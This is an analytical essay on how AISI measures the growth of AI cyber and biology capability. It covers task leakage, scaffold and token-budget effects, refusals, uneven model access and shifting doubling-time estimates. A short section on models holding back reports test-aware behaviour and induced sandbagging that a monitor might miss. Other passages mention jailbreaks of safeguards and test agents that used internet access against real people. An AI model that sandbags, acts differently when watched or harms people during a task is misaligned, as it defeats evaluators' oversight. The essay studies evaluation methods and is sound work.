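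AISI's cyber suite has reached the same point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt.

### Tasks that models have seen before

Much of a model's training text comes from the internet, so it may include public tasks and their solutions. The model can then succeed on those tasks by reproducing memorized answers. This leakage tends to make trends too steep, because only models trained after a task became public could have been trained on it.

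Of the 47 cyber challenges that AISI used in 2024, 15 were public, according to NIST. Suppose that a new model would normally solve half of these, but solves them all because it has seen the solutions. Its average over the 47 challenges would be 16 points too high (50 × 15/47). With this share of public tasks, the error could be larger only if the model would otherwise have solved fewer than half of them. An error of 16 points would be serious in a rise of 41 points, but more than half of the rise would remain.

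Private tasks offer better but incomplete protection. When AISI tests a model through its developer's connection, the text of every task passes through the developer's systems. AISI has said that evaluators need ways to protect their tests, such as guarantees that a company won't log them, but it does not say which companies have given such guarantees. Running the same private tasks on every new model makes the results comparable but gives the tasks more chances to leak.

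Keeping the tests secret also can't stop developers from training models on public exercises of the same type, such as those from the many "capture the flag" competitions. A higher score from this training is genuine progress if the model gets better at finding real weaknesses in software, but it overstates what the model can do elsewhere if the model only gets better at competition puzzles.

To check for leakage without revealing any tasks, AISI could publish separate trend lines for its public and private cyber challenges. If scores rose much faster on the public challenges than on private ones of similar difficulty, leakage would be the likely reason.

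## How much of the rise comes from better testing methods?

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. If testers used basic elicitation for an early model and better elicitation for a later one, a chart could show a 29-point gain even if the two models were equally capable.

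What counts as an error depends on whether the trend line is supposed to show fixed-setup scores or the capability ceiling. A fixed-setup score measures how well a model does with a particular scaffold, token budget and set of instructions. These scores are better for comparing models over time, because only the model changes. The capability ceiling is the best the model could do with strong elicitation. It matters more for risk, because a determined attacker can spend weeks on a scaffold and pay for far more tokens than a test allows. No test reaches the ceiling, so every score is a lower bound on it.

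A single trend line can't both compare models fairly and track the most they can do, because fair comparison requires testers to keep their methods the same, while tracking the most models can do requires improving those methods. If testers improve their methods without retesting older models, the line combines gains from better models with gains from better testing. Even METR's original time-horizon study did not avoid this problem entirely. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and it treats its time horizons as lower bounds.

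### What a better scaffold adds

For the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks. Staff changed the command-line tool, added material such as known attack patterns to the instructions, and reorganised the agent so it could handle longer tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than with AISI's previous best scaffold. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the previous one needed.

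AISI is inconsistent about which tasks it used to measure the gain. In the main text, it reports the gain on the development set, which staff used to tune the scaffold, but in the chart's caption it describes the development set as separate from the tasks on the chart. If AISI measured the gain on the development set, the reported gain is probably too large, because staff would have kept changes that happened to suit those tasks.

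An invented example shows how much of a published rise a new scaffold could explain. Testers run an early model and a later model with both an old and a new scaffold:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 10% | 15% |
| Later model | 40% | 50% |

Suppose the Institute publishes only the early model's score with the old scaffold and the later model's score with the new one. The chart shows a rise of 40 points, from 10% to 50%. But the later model beats the early one by 30 points with the old scaffold and by 35 with the new one, so 5 to 10 points of the published rise come from the scaffold. More data doesn't narrow that range, because 5 of those points appear only when the better model is combined with the better scaffold.

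Testers who have published such a chart can get a first estimate by running the later model with the old scaffold. This is usually easier than running the early model with the new scaffold, because developers withdraw old models.

AISI may have tested 2023 models with the older scaffold and 2025 models with the new one. If so, and if the new scaffold also added 9.8 points on apprentice-level tasks, it would account for almost a quarter of the 41-point rise. The true share could be larger, because AISI's previous best scaffold may have been much better than the one AISI started with. But the new scaffold could explain the whole rise only if the 2023 models could complete half the apprentice-level tasks with it.

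On SWE-bench, AISI found a much larger effect. It compared the best models in a simple scaffold, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, with the best agents built by outside developers. The outside scaffolds' advantage peaked in late 2024 at almost 40%, apparently in percentage points, and has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the best agents are running out of tasks to solve, or whether scaffold developers haven't caught up with the newest models.

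The two lines show different rates of progress. The best-scaffold line rose faster while the gap was widening, and the simple-scaffold line has risen faster since. But both rose, and later results with simple scaffolds leave little doubt that the models themselves improved. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for a frontier model in a deliberately minimal scaffold. That is 41 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with little elicitation and 12 points above its score with a lot. The minimal setups differed, so the comparison is approximate.

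Statistical analysis alone often can't separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds, because new models and new scaffolds arrive together. For this reason, *CurveShift* (2026) can't attribute the significant improvement it finds on hard tasks in METR's data to the models. It also finds a significant improvement on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that models take without a scaffold. AISI's biology questions may offer a similar check, because they test written answers and presumably need little or no scaffold. The best score on them still rose by about 38 points.

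### What a bigger budget adds

A larger token budget gives a model more chances to test ideas and recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular measured this effect on private cyber tasks, using models released before and during November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI's tests allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular's allowed up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. Both organisations used software that helped the models keep track of earlier work, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once.

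Older and newer models all did better with larger token budgets, but newer ones gained more. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it can't fully separate the effects of the scaffold from those of the model.

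*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work. All five authors work at AISI, and two also have university posts. Their data include ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, each with five attempts at 71 cyber tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in the token budget. So even 20 times AISI's usual budget of 2.5 million tokens was not enough to show the models' full capability.

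The effect varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five public benchmarks, with the same scaffold throughout, and compared their scores at typical budgets with those at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
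| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software engineering don't imply that a budget of 2.5 million tokens is enough for AISI's software tasks, because the comparison starts at much larger budgets. The results also don't establish what would happen on AISI's biology questions, since scores rose 11.9 points on one benchmark of written questions and barely rose on the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models could also repeatedly submit new answers. Their scores rose 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when the testers didn't.

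Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, reports that larger token budgets have a particularly large effect in cybersecurity. Its study used 291 tasks and recruited ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

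Part of this jump may be luck. According to a summary called *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus gave the larger budget to the tasks the model had failed. The model therefore got a second chance at those tasks as well as more tokens.

The more random the failures are, the more a second attempt could lengthen the time horizon. Suppose the model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon, and its success on tasks of the same length is pure luck. A second attempt with the original budget would then lengthen the 50% time horizon by a factor of about 2.8, compared with the reported factor of 3.4. In practice, models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so luck probably explains much less than that. Lyptus could measure luck's share of the increase by rerunning the failed tasks with two million tokens.

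The Lyptus researchers take the result as a sign that they are still underestimating the rate of progress. It suggests that GPT-5.3 Codex is more capable than its first score indicated. But their estimate of the rate would be too low only if older models gained proportionally less from the extra tokens, and re-running one recent model doesn't test that.

More tokens or time can raise a model's score without revealing a deeper skill. When *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, the model solved 47 of the 49 first-tier code-breaking tasks, up from 42. The paper attributes the benchmark's overall gains to more time to build and run attacks, not to new code-breaking ability. The extra successes still matter to someone worried about attacks.

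### How the errors bend the line

If testers improve their elicitation but never re-run older models, the trend line rises faster than it would under a fixed setup. Testing every model with the same setup avoids that error, but the best score a model could reach with ideal elicitation can still rise faster or more slowly than the fixed-setup score.

A low token budget makes the ceiling's growth look too small if newer models benefit more from extra tokens. AISI's finding about doublings gives a rough formula:

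score with budget *T* = score with 2.5 million tokens + gain per doubling × log₂(*T* / 2.5 million)

Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million takes about 4.3 doublings. For example, an older model might score 20% at the lower budget and gain 2 points per doubling, while a newer one scores 40% and gains 5. At 50 million tokens, they would score about 29% and 62%, so the gap between them would grow from 20 points to about 33.

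Raising the budget can instead make progress look slower if the newer model is already close to a perfect score. A model that solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most 5 points from a larger budget, while an older one may gain 20, which would shrink the measured gap between them.

A simple scaffold can instead make growth in the ceiling look too large. This happens if older models need elaborate scaffolds to do their best and newer ones don't, because a simple scaffold then holds the older models back more. The narrowing gap on SWE-bench fits this explanation. So does *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which reports large gains from scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and argues that stronger models have less to gain because they leave fewer errors to correct. AISI's own scaffold experiment can't test this explanation because it covered only one model.

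Repeated attempts also seem to favour older models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On all five public benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the ten attempts, though the pattern is uncertain with only six models. Testers using repeated attempts would therefore raise the early part of a trend line more than the late part.

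For cyber tasks, the evidence about token budgets is stronger than the evidence about scaffolds. AISI found on its own tasks that newer models gain more from larger token budgets, whereas the evidence that the gap between scaffolds is narrowing comes from a software benchmark that may be close to saturation. A trend line based on a low token budget and a simple scaffold is therefore more likely to understate than to exaggerate growth in the best cyber performance models can reach, as long as the newest models are not near a perfect score.

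### AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens

For its 2026 cyber time horizons, AISI uses a simple scaffold and allows every model 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable. It acknowledges that both choices lead it to underestimate what models can do.

AISI also uses the cap because, without it, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap makes the suite harder without adding harder tasks. With the cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

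The line, and the doubling times AISI calculates from it, therefore describe what models can do within 2.5 million tokens. Models can improve on this measure by solving harder tasks or by using fewer tokens on the same ones, and both seem to have happened. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more of the cyber tasks and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. With a larger budget, older models would have enough tokens to finish some of the tasks they solve slowly, and the part of the newer models' lead that comes from using fewer tokens would shrink.

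Results are comparable only if AISI keeps both the token cap and the scaffold the same. AISI's improved 2025 scaffold reached a given success rate with about an eighth of the tokens, so a model using it would get much more done with 2.5 million tokens.

The token cap can hide what a model is able to do. AISI allows far more tokens in its cyber ranges, and in December 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into one of them, a simulated company network with strong defences called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is 29 times the cap of 2.5 million tokens, so a capped test would almost certainly have recorded a failure. AISI calls even these results "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity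 test* (2026). It thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

Testing with larger token budgets need not be very expensive on shorter tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,000 per model, so cost alone is a weak reason not to re-test the older models that are still available.

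Testers can get scores for several token budgets from the same runs. They set a high limit, record how many tokens each successful attempt used before succeeding, and then count only the successes that came within a lower limit. Suppose four of five attempts succeed, after 1, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens. The success rate is 40% at 2.5 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes claims about budgets as most credible when they rest on this kind of comparison, because the model and the runs are the same.

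A score calculated for a low token limit from a longer run could be too low, because a model that knows its limit is tight may work differently and do better. Testers also can't use a run with a low limit to find out what would have happened with a higher one, which is a problem for any old AISI runs that stopped at 2.5 million tokens. But for the ten models with runs of up to 50 million tokens, AISI could draw one trend line at the old cap and another much closer to the ceiling.

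### Models that hold back

Scores would also understate what models can do if models deliberately did badly. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for this, and found no case in which a model's written reasoning stated an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could have missed a model that held back without writing down its reasons, and AISI has shown that models can underperform when told to. If newer models deliberately underperformed more than older ones, the trend line would understate the rise in capability.

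### Should better scaffolds count as progress?

Gains from scaffolds arguably belong in the trend. A language model can't attack a network without a scaffold, so the ability of the whole system is what matters for security. AISI counts agents among the causes of recent progress, and thinks better reasoning and better scaffolds are probably reinforcing each other. On this view, the rise from 10% to 50% in the invented example is entirely real, because people could get 10% from AI at the earlier date and 50% at the later one, and an attack would do the same harm whichever part of the system had improved.

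This argument is sound if the better scaffold depended on methods that nobody had at the earlier date, but not if the testers were only catching up with what skilled people could already do. AISI gained its 9.8 points in two weeks, partly by changing a command-line tool and the instructions, and a capable attacker might have made similar changes earlier. If so, the early model in the example could have scored at least 15% all along, and the rise would be at most 35 points.

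AISI's best-scaffold line on SWE-bench largely avoids this problem because it pairs the strongest model with the best outside agent of the time. The cyber charts don't show whether AISI tested each model with a scaffold from the same period. If AISI used a scaffold built a year after a model's release, the improvement from the scaffold would appear in the wrong year.

Re-running old models with new scaffolds doesn't show what was possible at the time either. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, strong AI models designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and all 72 runs beat the score it got without a scaffold. According to the paper, this is because the stronger model works out the structure of a task once and builds it into software that the weaker model can follow. With such a scaffold, a model from 2023 might score higher than anyone could have got it to score in 2023. Re-running the old model would still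 be the right way to compare it with a newer one, but its original score with the best scaffold of its day would be a better guide to the risk at the time.

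## Were all the models tested under the same access?

AISI didn't have the same access to every model. In the appendix to the Trends Report, it says it tested some models "ahead of public release or with different safeguards" and often couldn't fine-tune a model. One model could therefore score higher than another simply because its developer had switched off a filter, and the appendix doesn't identify which data points are affected.

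### Four kinds of access

Testers who use a model's public interface get the same product as customers, including its safeguards. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, and some add separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers.

Testers can also get a checkpoint before the public does. AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, but the oldest models on the charts were already public when it started.

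A developer may instead weaken the safeguards for testing, by turning off the filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version that hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful instructions. Turning off the filters doesn't remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and AISI tests these open models where they are relevant. It can run them on its own computers, fine-tune them, remove their safeguards and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

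*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone describe levels of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Those labels would be too coarse for a trend line, because black-box access usually means that testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. That is true of both a public chatbot and an unreleased checkpoint with its filters off.

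### When a model refuses

If testers count a refusal as a failed attempt, the score measures willingness as well as ability. Suppose a model can do 50% of the tasks but refuses a fifth of all attempts, regardless of difficulty:

score = ability × (1 − refusal rate) = 50% × 0.8 = 40%

Testers who record refusals separately can divide 40% by 0.8 to recover the 50%. But this works only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. If the model refuses only attempts that would have failed anyway, it still scores 50%, and the correction raises that to 62.5%. If it refuses only attempts that would have succeeded, it scores 30%, and the correction raises that to only 37.5%.

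Partial refusals are harder to handle. A model may give a deliberately vague answer to a question about a dangerous chemical, and the grader will mark it as poor.

Refusals bend a trend when they become more or less common. In this invented example, each model is more able than the last but also more cautious:

| | Ability | Refusal rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 10% | 27% |
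| Model 3 | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Model 4 | 50% | 30% | 35% |

Ability rises by 30 points, but the scores rise by only 15 and seem to level off. If the developer then provides a version of model 4 that never refuses, model 4's score jumps to 50%. The last step on the chart becomes 18 points instead of 10, which looks like a sudden acceleration. If model 1 had also refused 30% of attempts, it would have scored 14%, and the total rise would be 36 points, more than the true 30.

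The appendix doesn't explain how AISI counted refusals, but if they counted as failures, we can estimate how much they could have distorted the trend. The best score on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% to 50%. If the 2023 model refused a fifth of attempts and the 2025 model refused none, the 2023 score would have been about 11% without refusals, and the rise would have been 39 percentage points instead of 41. If only the 2025 model refused a fifth, its score would have been 62.5% without refusals, and the rise would have been more than 53 points. The same refusal rate lowers a strong model's score by far more points than a weak model's. For refusals to explain the entire rise, the 2023 model would have had to refuse 82% of attempts, and AISI would surely have noticed that.

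Refusals could distort the biology line more because it starts higher. If the best model of 2022 refused a fifth of the questions and the best model of 2025 refused none, the rise after correcting for refusals would be 32 points instead of 38.

Safeguards changed over the period. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort it needed to get round the safeguards of two models released six months apart (to "jailbreak" them) for certain harmful requests. A model that is harder to jailbreak doesn't necessarily refuse more often. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so it could in principle have done so for the trend lines too. If it instead tested the models with their safeguards intact, the lines are probably too flat. If only the early models had their safeguards intact, the lines are too steep, though the cyber line by only a few points.

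### Fine-tuning and time to test

A model may be able to do a task and still fail it because it stops early or has learned to avoid the subject. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, can correct this where better instructions can't. In October 2024, UK AISI said outside evaluators need fine-tuning access, a helpful-only version of the model, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. When it published the Trends Report 14 months later, it still often lacked fine-tuning access.

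*Updates on AISI's work* describes an AI Security Institute study of whether leaving material out of the training data can safeguard open protein models. The filtering was effective, but it didn't necessarily hold up against fine-tuning. A test without fine-tuning could therefore give such a model a low score for an ability that anyone with the weights might restore. The Trends Report is about language models, so this study can't be used to estimate how much the report's scores understate their abilities.

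It is also unclear whether the lack of fine-tuning makes the trend lines too steep or too shallow. Older models were probably worse at following instructions, so they might have gained more from extra training, in which case the lines overstate the growth in what models could do at their best. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which would help newer models more because they are more cautious. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and then the higher score doesn't describe the model the developer released.

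How long AISI has a model also matters. In 2024, AISI described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they produce concerning or surprising results, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, including elicitation tailored to the model. The most thorough testing takes several weeks and involves outside experts or human trials.

Reserving manual elicitation for models that look surprising is a sensible way to look for danger with limited time, but it could exaggerate a trend. Suppose two models score 30% and 40% on the automated tests, and manual elicitation would add 5 points to either. If only the second model gets it, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. AISI could avoid this by plotting only the automated results, and may have done so.

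### Checkpoints from before the release

A checkpoint that AISI tests early may be weaker than the released model because the developer hasn't finished training it. It may be stronger, for example, if the developer later makes the model more cautious or cheaper to run. AISI has published separate results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't treat a model's name as enough to identify what it tested.

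The difference is probably small for most of the models in the Trends Report. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside testers often received the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo considers this too late to catch some of the worst risks, but a late checkpoint is useful for a trend line because it closely resembles the released product.

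AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, similar to the one to be released, to gain time. In 2024, it said that how to define "sufficiently similar" was an open question. If proxies scored 3 points lower on average than the released models, and AISI used them only for recent models, the end of the trend line would be 3 points too low.

### The date on the axis

The opposite problem affects some older models, for which AISI tested later checkpoints but plotted the results at the models' original release dates. AISI infers that this may understate the pace of improvement, which is correct if the later checkpoint was better than the original and the point sits near the start of the trend line.

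METR's results on its old suite suggest how large the effect can be. The time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released about 32 months later, which means it doubled about every 5.6 months. If METR had instead tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (8.5 minutes) and plotted it at the March release date, the doubling time would have been about 6.3 months. On METR's new suite, the two versions of GPT-4 have almost equal time horizons, so the mistake would have made practically no difference.

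The inference fails if an update made a model worse at the tested tasks, perhaps because the developer trained it to refuse more. The early score is then too low, which makes the trend line too steep.

Uneven access can also distort part of a trend line. Suppose the best models at the start of 2022, 2024 and 2025 would have scored 5%, 20% and 50% at release, but AISI tested an improved checkpoint of the 2024 model and recorded 30%. The total rise is still 45 points, but progress looks faster than it was up to 2024 (12.5 points a year instead of 7.5) and slower afterwards (20 points a year instead of 30), which hides most of the acceleration.

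Release dates can also distort the trend when developers hold models back. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grew from one month to four over 24 months of technical progress, the chart would spread that progress over 27 months and make it look 11% slower. AISI's dates would still be accurate for when people could first use the models, but even that is becoming harder to define. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only.

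### Who decides what AISI can test?

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Developers therefore decide what kind of access AISI gets for each data point, and they can change their minds.

In September 2026, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. Later that month, ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had tested them. In October, the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement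 did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

These events came too late to affect the Trends Report, but they could affect the next edition. If AISI has to wait until a model is public, it may have to test the version with full safeguards. A trend line whose earlier points came from unprotected checkpoints would then flatten for that reason alone. A model that only approved partners can use might be missing.

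AISI does not seem to want compulsory access. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 12 October 2026) says that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would rather help the industry agree on best practice. It also argues that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models. Testing at that stage may be better for safety, but the scores would be for checkpoints further from the eventual product.

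Some other evaluators are getting deeper access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that outside testing before deployment has mostly been done through external interfaces, and recommends giving evaluators access similar to that of employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 allowing four evaluators to receive checkpoints, source code and training data. AISI is not one of the four. With similar access, it would learn more about new models but would find them harder to compare with those from 2023.

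AISI has also changed what models themselves can access during a test. It used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. In August 2026, it reported that agents had used this access against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls it put in place before resuming most of its testing around the end of September. An agent that can no longer look things up online may score lower than an equally able one did before the change.

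### What a reader would need to know

To correct a line for differences in access, a reader would need several facts about each point. AISI's appendix gives most of them only in general terms:

| Fact about each point | What it would allow | What the appendix gives |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the checkpoint | Moving the point to the right date | Some models from before 2025 had later checkpoints |
| Tested before or after release | Separating early checkpoints from products | Some access came before release |
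| Safeguards on or off | Comparing models under equal conditions | Some safeguards differed from the public version |
| Refusal rate | Estimating the score without refusals | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Separating trained from prompted results | Access was often lacking |
| Length of the test period | Judging how much elicitation was possible | Nothing |

AISI could supply much of this information without naming a model. Some of its charts already use different symbols for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. It could also use different symbols for models tested with and without safeguards. Readers could then check whether the line still rises as fast among points of the same kind.

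## What does the doubling time measure, and why did it fall from eight months to under five?

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year instead of 2.8-fold. AISI later described the change as an acceleration, but the second estimate also covers a period that starts almost two years later. If progress had already sped up by the end of 2024, the later start alone would shorten the doubling time.

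### From human hours to a doubling time

AISI took its method from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR hired skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. (The geometric mean of 30 and 120 minutes is 60 minutes.) Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful attempt. Each model attempted every task about eight times.

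For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that links its chance of success *p* on a task to the task's length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The fit finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's results. When a task's length equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β is the slope of the curve, and it determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for *t* gives the time horizon at any success rate:

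horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of 80 minutes and a β of 0.86 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. On the same curve, it has a 28% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 13% chance for a 12-hour one.

A 50% time horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

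The last step is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the best models' time horizons:

log₂(horizon) = *a* + *b* × release date

If the dates are in months, the line rises by *b* doublings a month, and the doubling time is 1/*b* months. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240.

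They trust the slope of this line more than the time horizon of any one model. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every model's time horizon will be too short by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, that moves the whole line down without changing its slope. This argument works only if all the models were tested on the same tasks.

Choosing 80% instead of 50% also has little effect on the doubling time unless β changes over time. If β is the same for every model, the 80% time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% one, so both double at the same rate. In METR's data, the 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, almost the same as at 50%. β could rise if newer models fail less often on short tasks. If it rose from 0.7 to 0.9 over 28 months while the 50% time horizon doubled every eight months, the 80% time horizon would double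 every 6.8 months.

AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both levels, so β probably didn't change much in its data. The switch to the 80% level in the February estimate is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

### Does eight months fit the rise that AISI reports?

The Trends Report gives a rise from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, a period of about 28 months. Going from ten minutes to exactly an hour is a sixfold rise, or 2.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of almost 11 months. Doubling every eight months would produce 3.5 doublings over the same period, or an elevenfold rise.

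The words "less than" and "over" allow for a larger rise, which can close this gap. A rise from seven minutes to 80 minutes, for instance, is elevenfold. Eighty minutes is plausible, because AISI later put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes. If the ratio between 50% and 80% time horizons is the same as in METR's data, the model's 50% time horizon was between 64 and 96 minutes.

The chart doesn't help much with the lower figure. In the PDF edition, AISI uses a linear scale that runs up to 105 minutes, so readers can hardly tell a point at five minutes from one at ten. Yet if the line ends at 80 minutes, the doubling time is seven months if it starts at five minutes and more than nine if it starts at ten. On a logarithmic scale, the early points would be as easy to read as the late ones.

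AISI calls eight months "an estimated upper bound" without explaining why. The most likely reason is that it plotted later checkpoints of some older models at the models' original release dates, which probably makes the estimated doubling time too long.

If this were the only error, eight months would be an upper bound on the true doubling time. It isn't a statistical upper bound, because AISI gives no confidence interval, and other errors could make the estimate too short. For example, if AISI gave the newer models a better scaffold, the doubling time of the models themselves could be longer than eight months.

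### Two estimates of one history

The two estimates differ in more than their dates:

| | November 2025 estimate | February 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| Success level | 50% and 80% | 80% |
| Start of the period | early 2023, going by the Trends Report | late 2024, when reasoning models appeared |
| Length of the tasks | expert estimates | timed attempts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
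| Token budget | not stated | 2.5 million per task |

The description of the task lengths on the right dates from May 2026, so AISI may have added some of the timed attempts after February. AISI doesn't say whether both estimates used the same tasks, and the Trends Report names no models, so readers can't check which models the two fits share.

The second estimate covers about 16 months, from late 2024 to February 2026, and the Trends Report already covered models released in the first 12 of those months. Compared with the first estimate, the second leaves out nearly two years of older results and adds only a few months of new ones.

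The new results could not have brought the doubling time down to 4.7 months without the later start. Doubling every 4.7 months from February 2023 to February 2026 would have raised the 50% time horizon 200-fold. Even if it had started at five minutes, it would have reached about 17 hours, which is longer than any task in AISI's cyber suite.

But both estimates can describe the same history. If the time horizon doubled every 11 months until late 2024 and every 4.7 months after that, it would double 3.5 times in the 28 months to mid-2025, or once every eight months on average. (A line fitted through evenly spaced models would give 8.7 months, because it uses every point rather than just the first and last.) In that case, the trend need not have changed between November and February. The speed-up would have begun more than a year earlier, and averaging over the longer period would have hidden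 it.

Results from other organisations show that a later start date can shorten the doubling time considerably, even when everything else stays the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The same proportional fall would take AISI's eight months to 5.4, which is about four fifths of the way to 4.7. Lyptus found a larger effect on cyber tasks, with doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. That is a fall of 42%, compared with 41% for AISI.

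But starting in late 2024, as AISI did, can give a very different answer. AISI used METR's data to calculate that 80% time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months (about 128 days) since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. That is almost the same as METR's 131 days since 2023. A start in January 2024 probably gives a shorter doubling time because it includes more of the jump from the older models to the first reasoning models. The comparison is rough because the success levels also differ and METR corrected its data between the two calculations.

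The later start could therefore explain most or possibly all of the fall in AISI's estimate, but METR's data don't prove that it did. AISI could check by refitting the data it had in November 2025 using only models released since late 2024. A result close to 4.7 months would mean the pace hadn't changed over the winter, while one close to eight months would mean the newest models or a change in the tests caused the fall.

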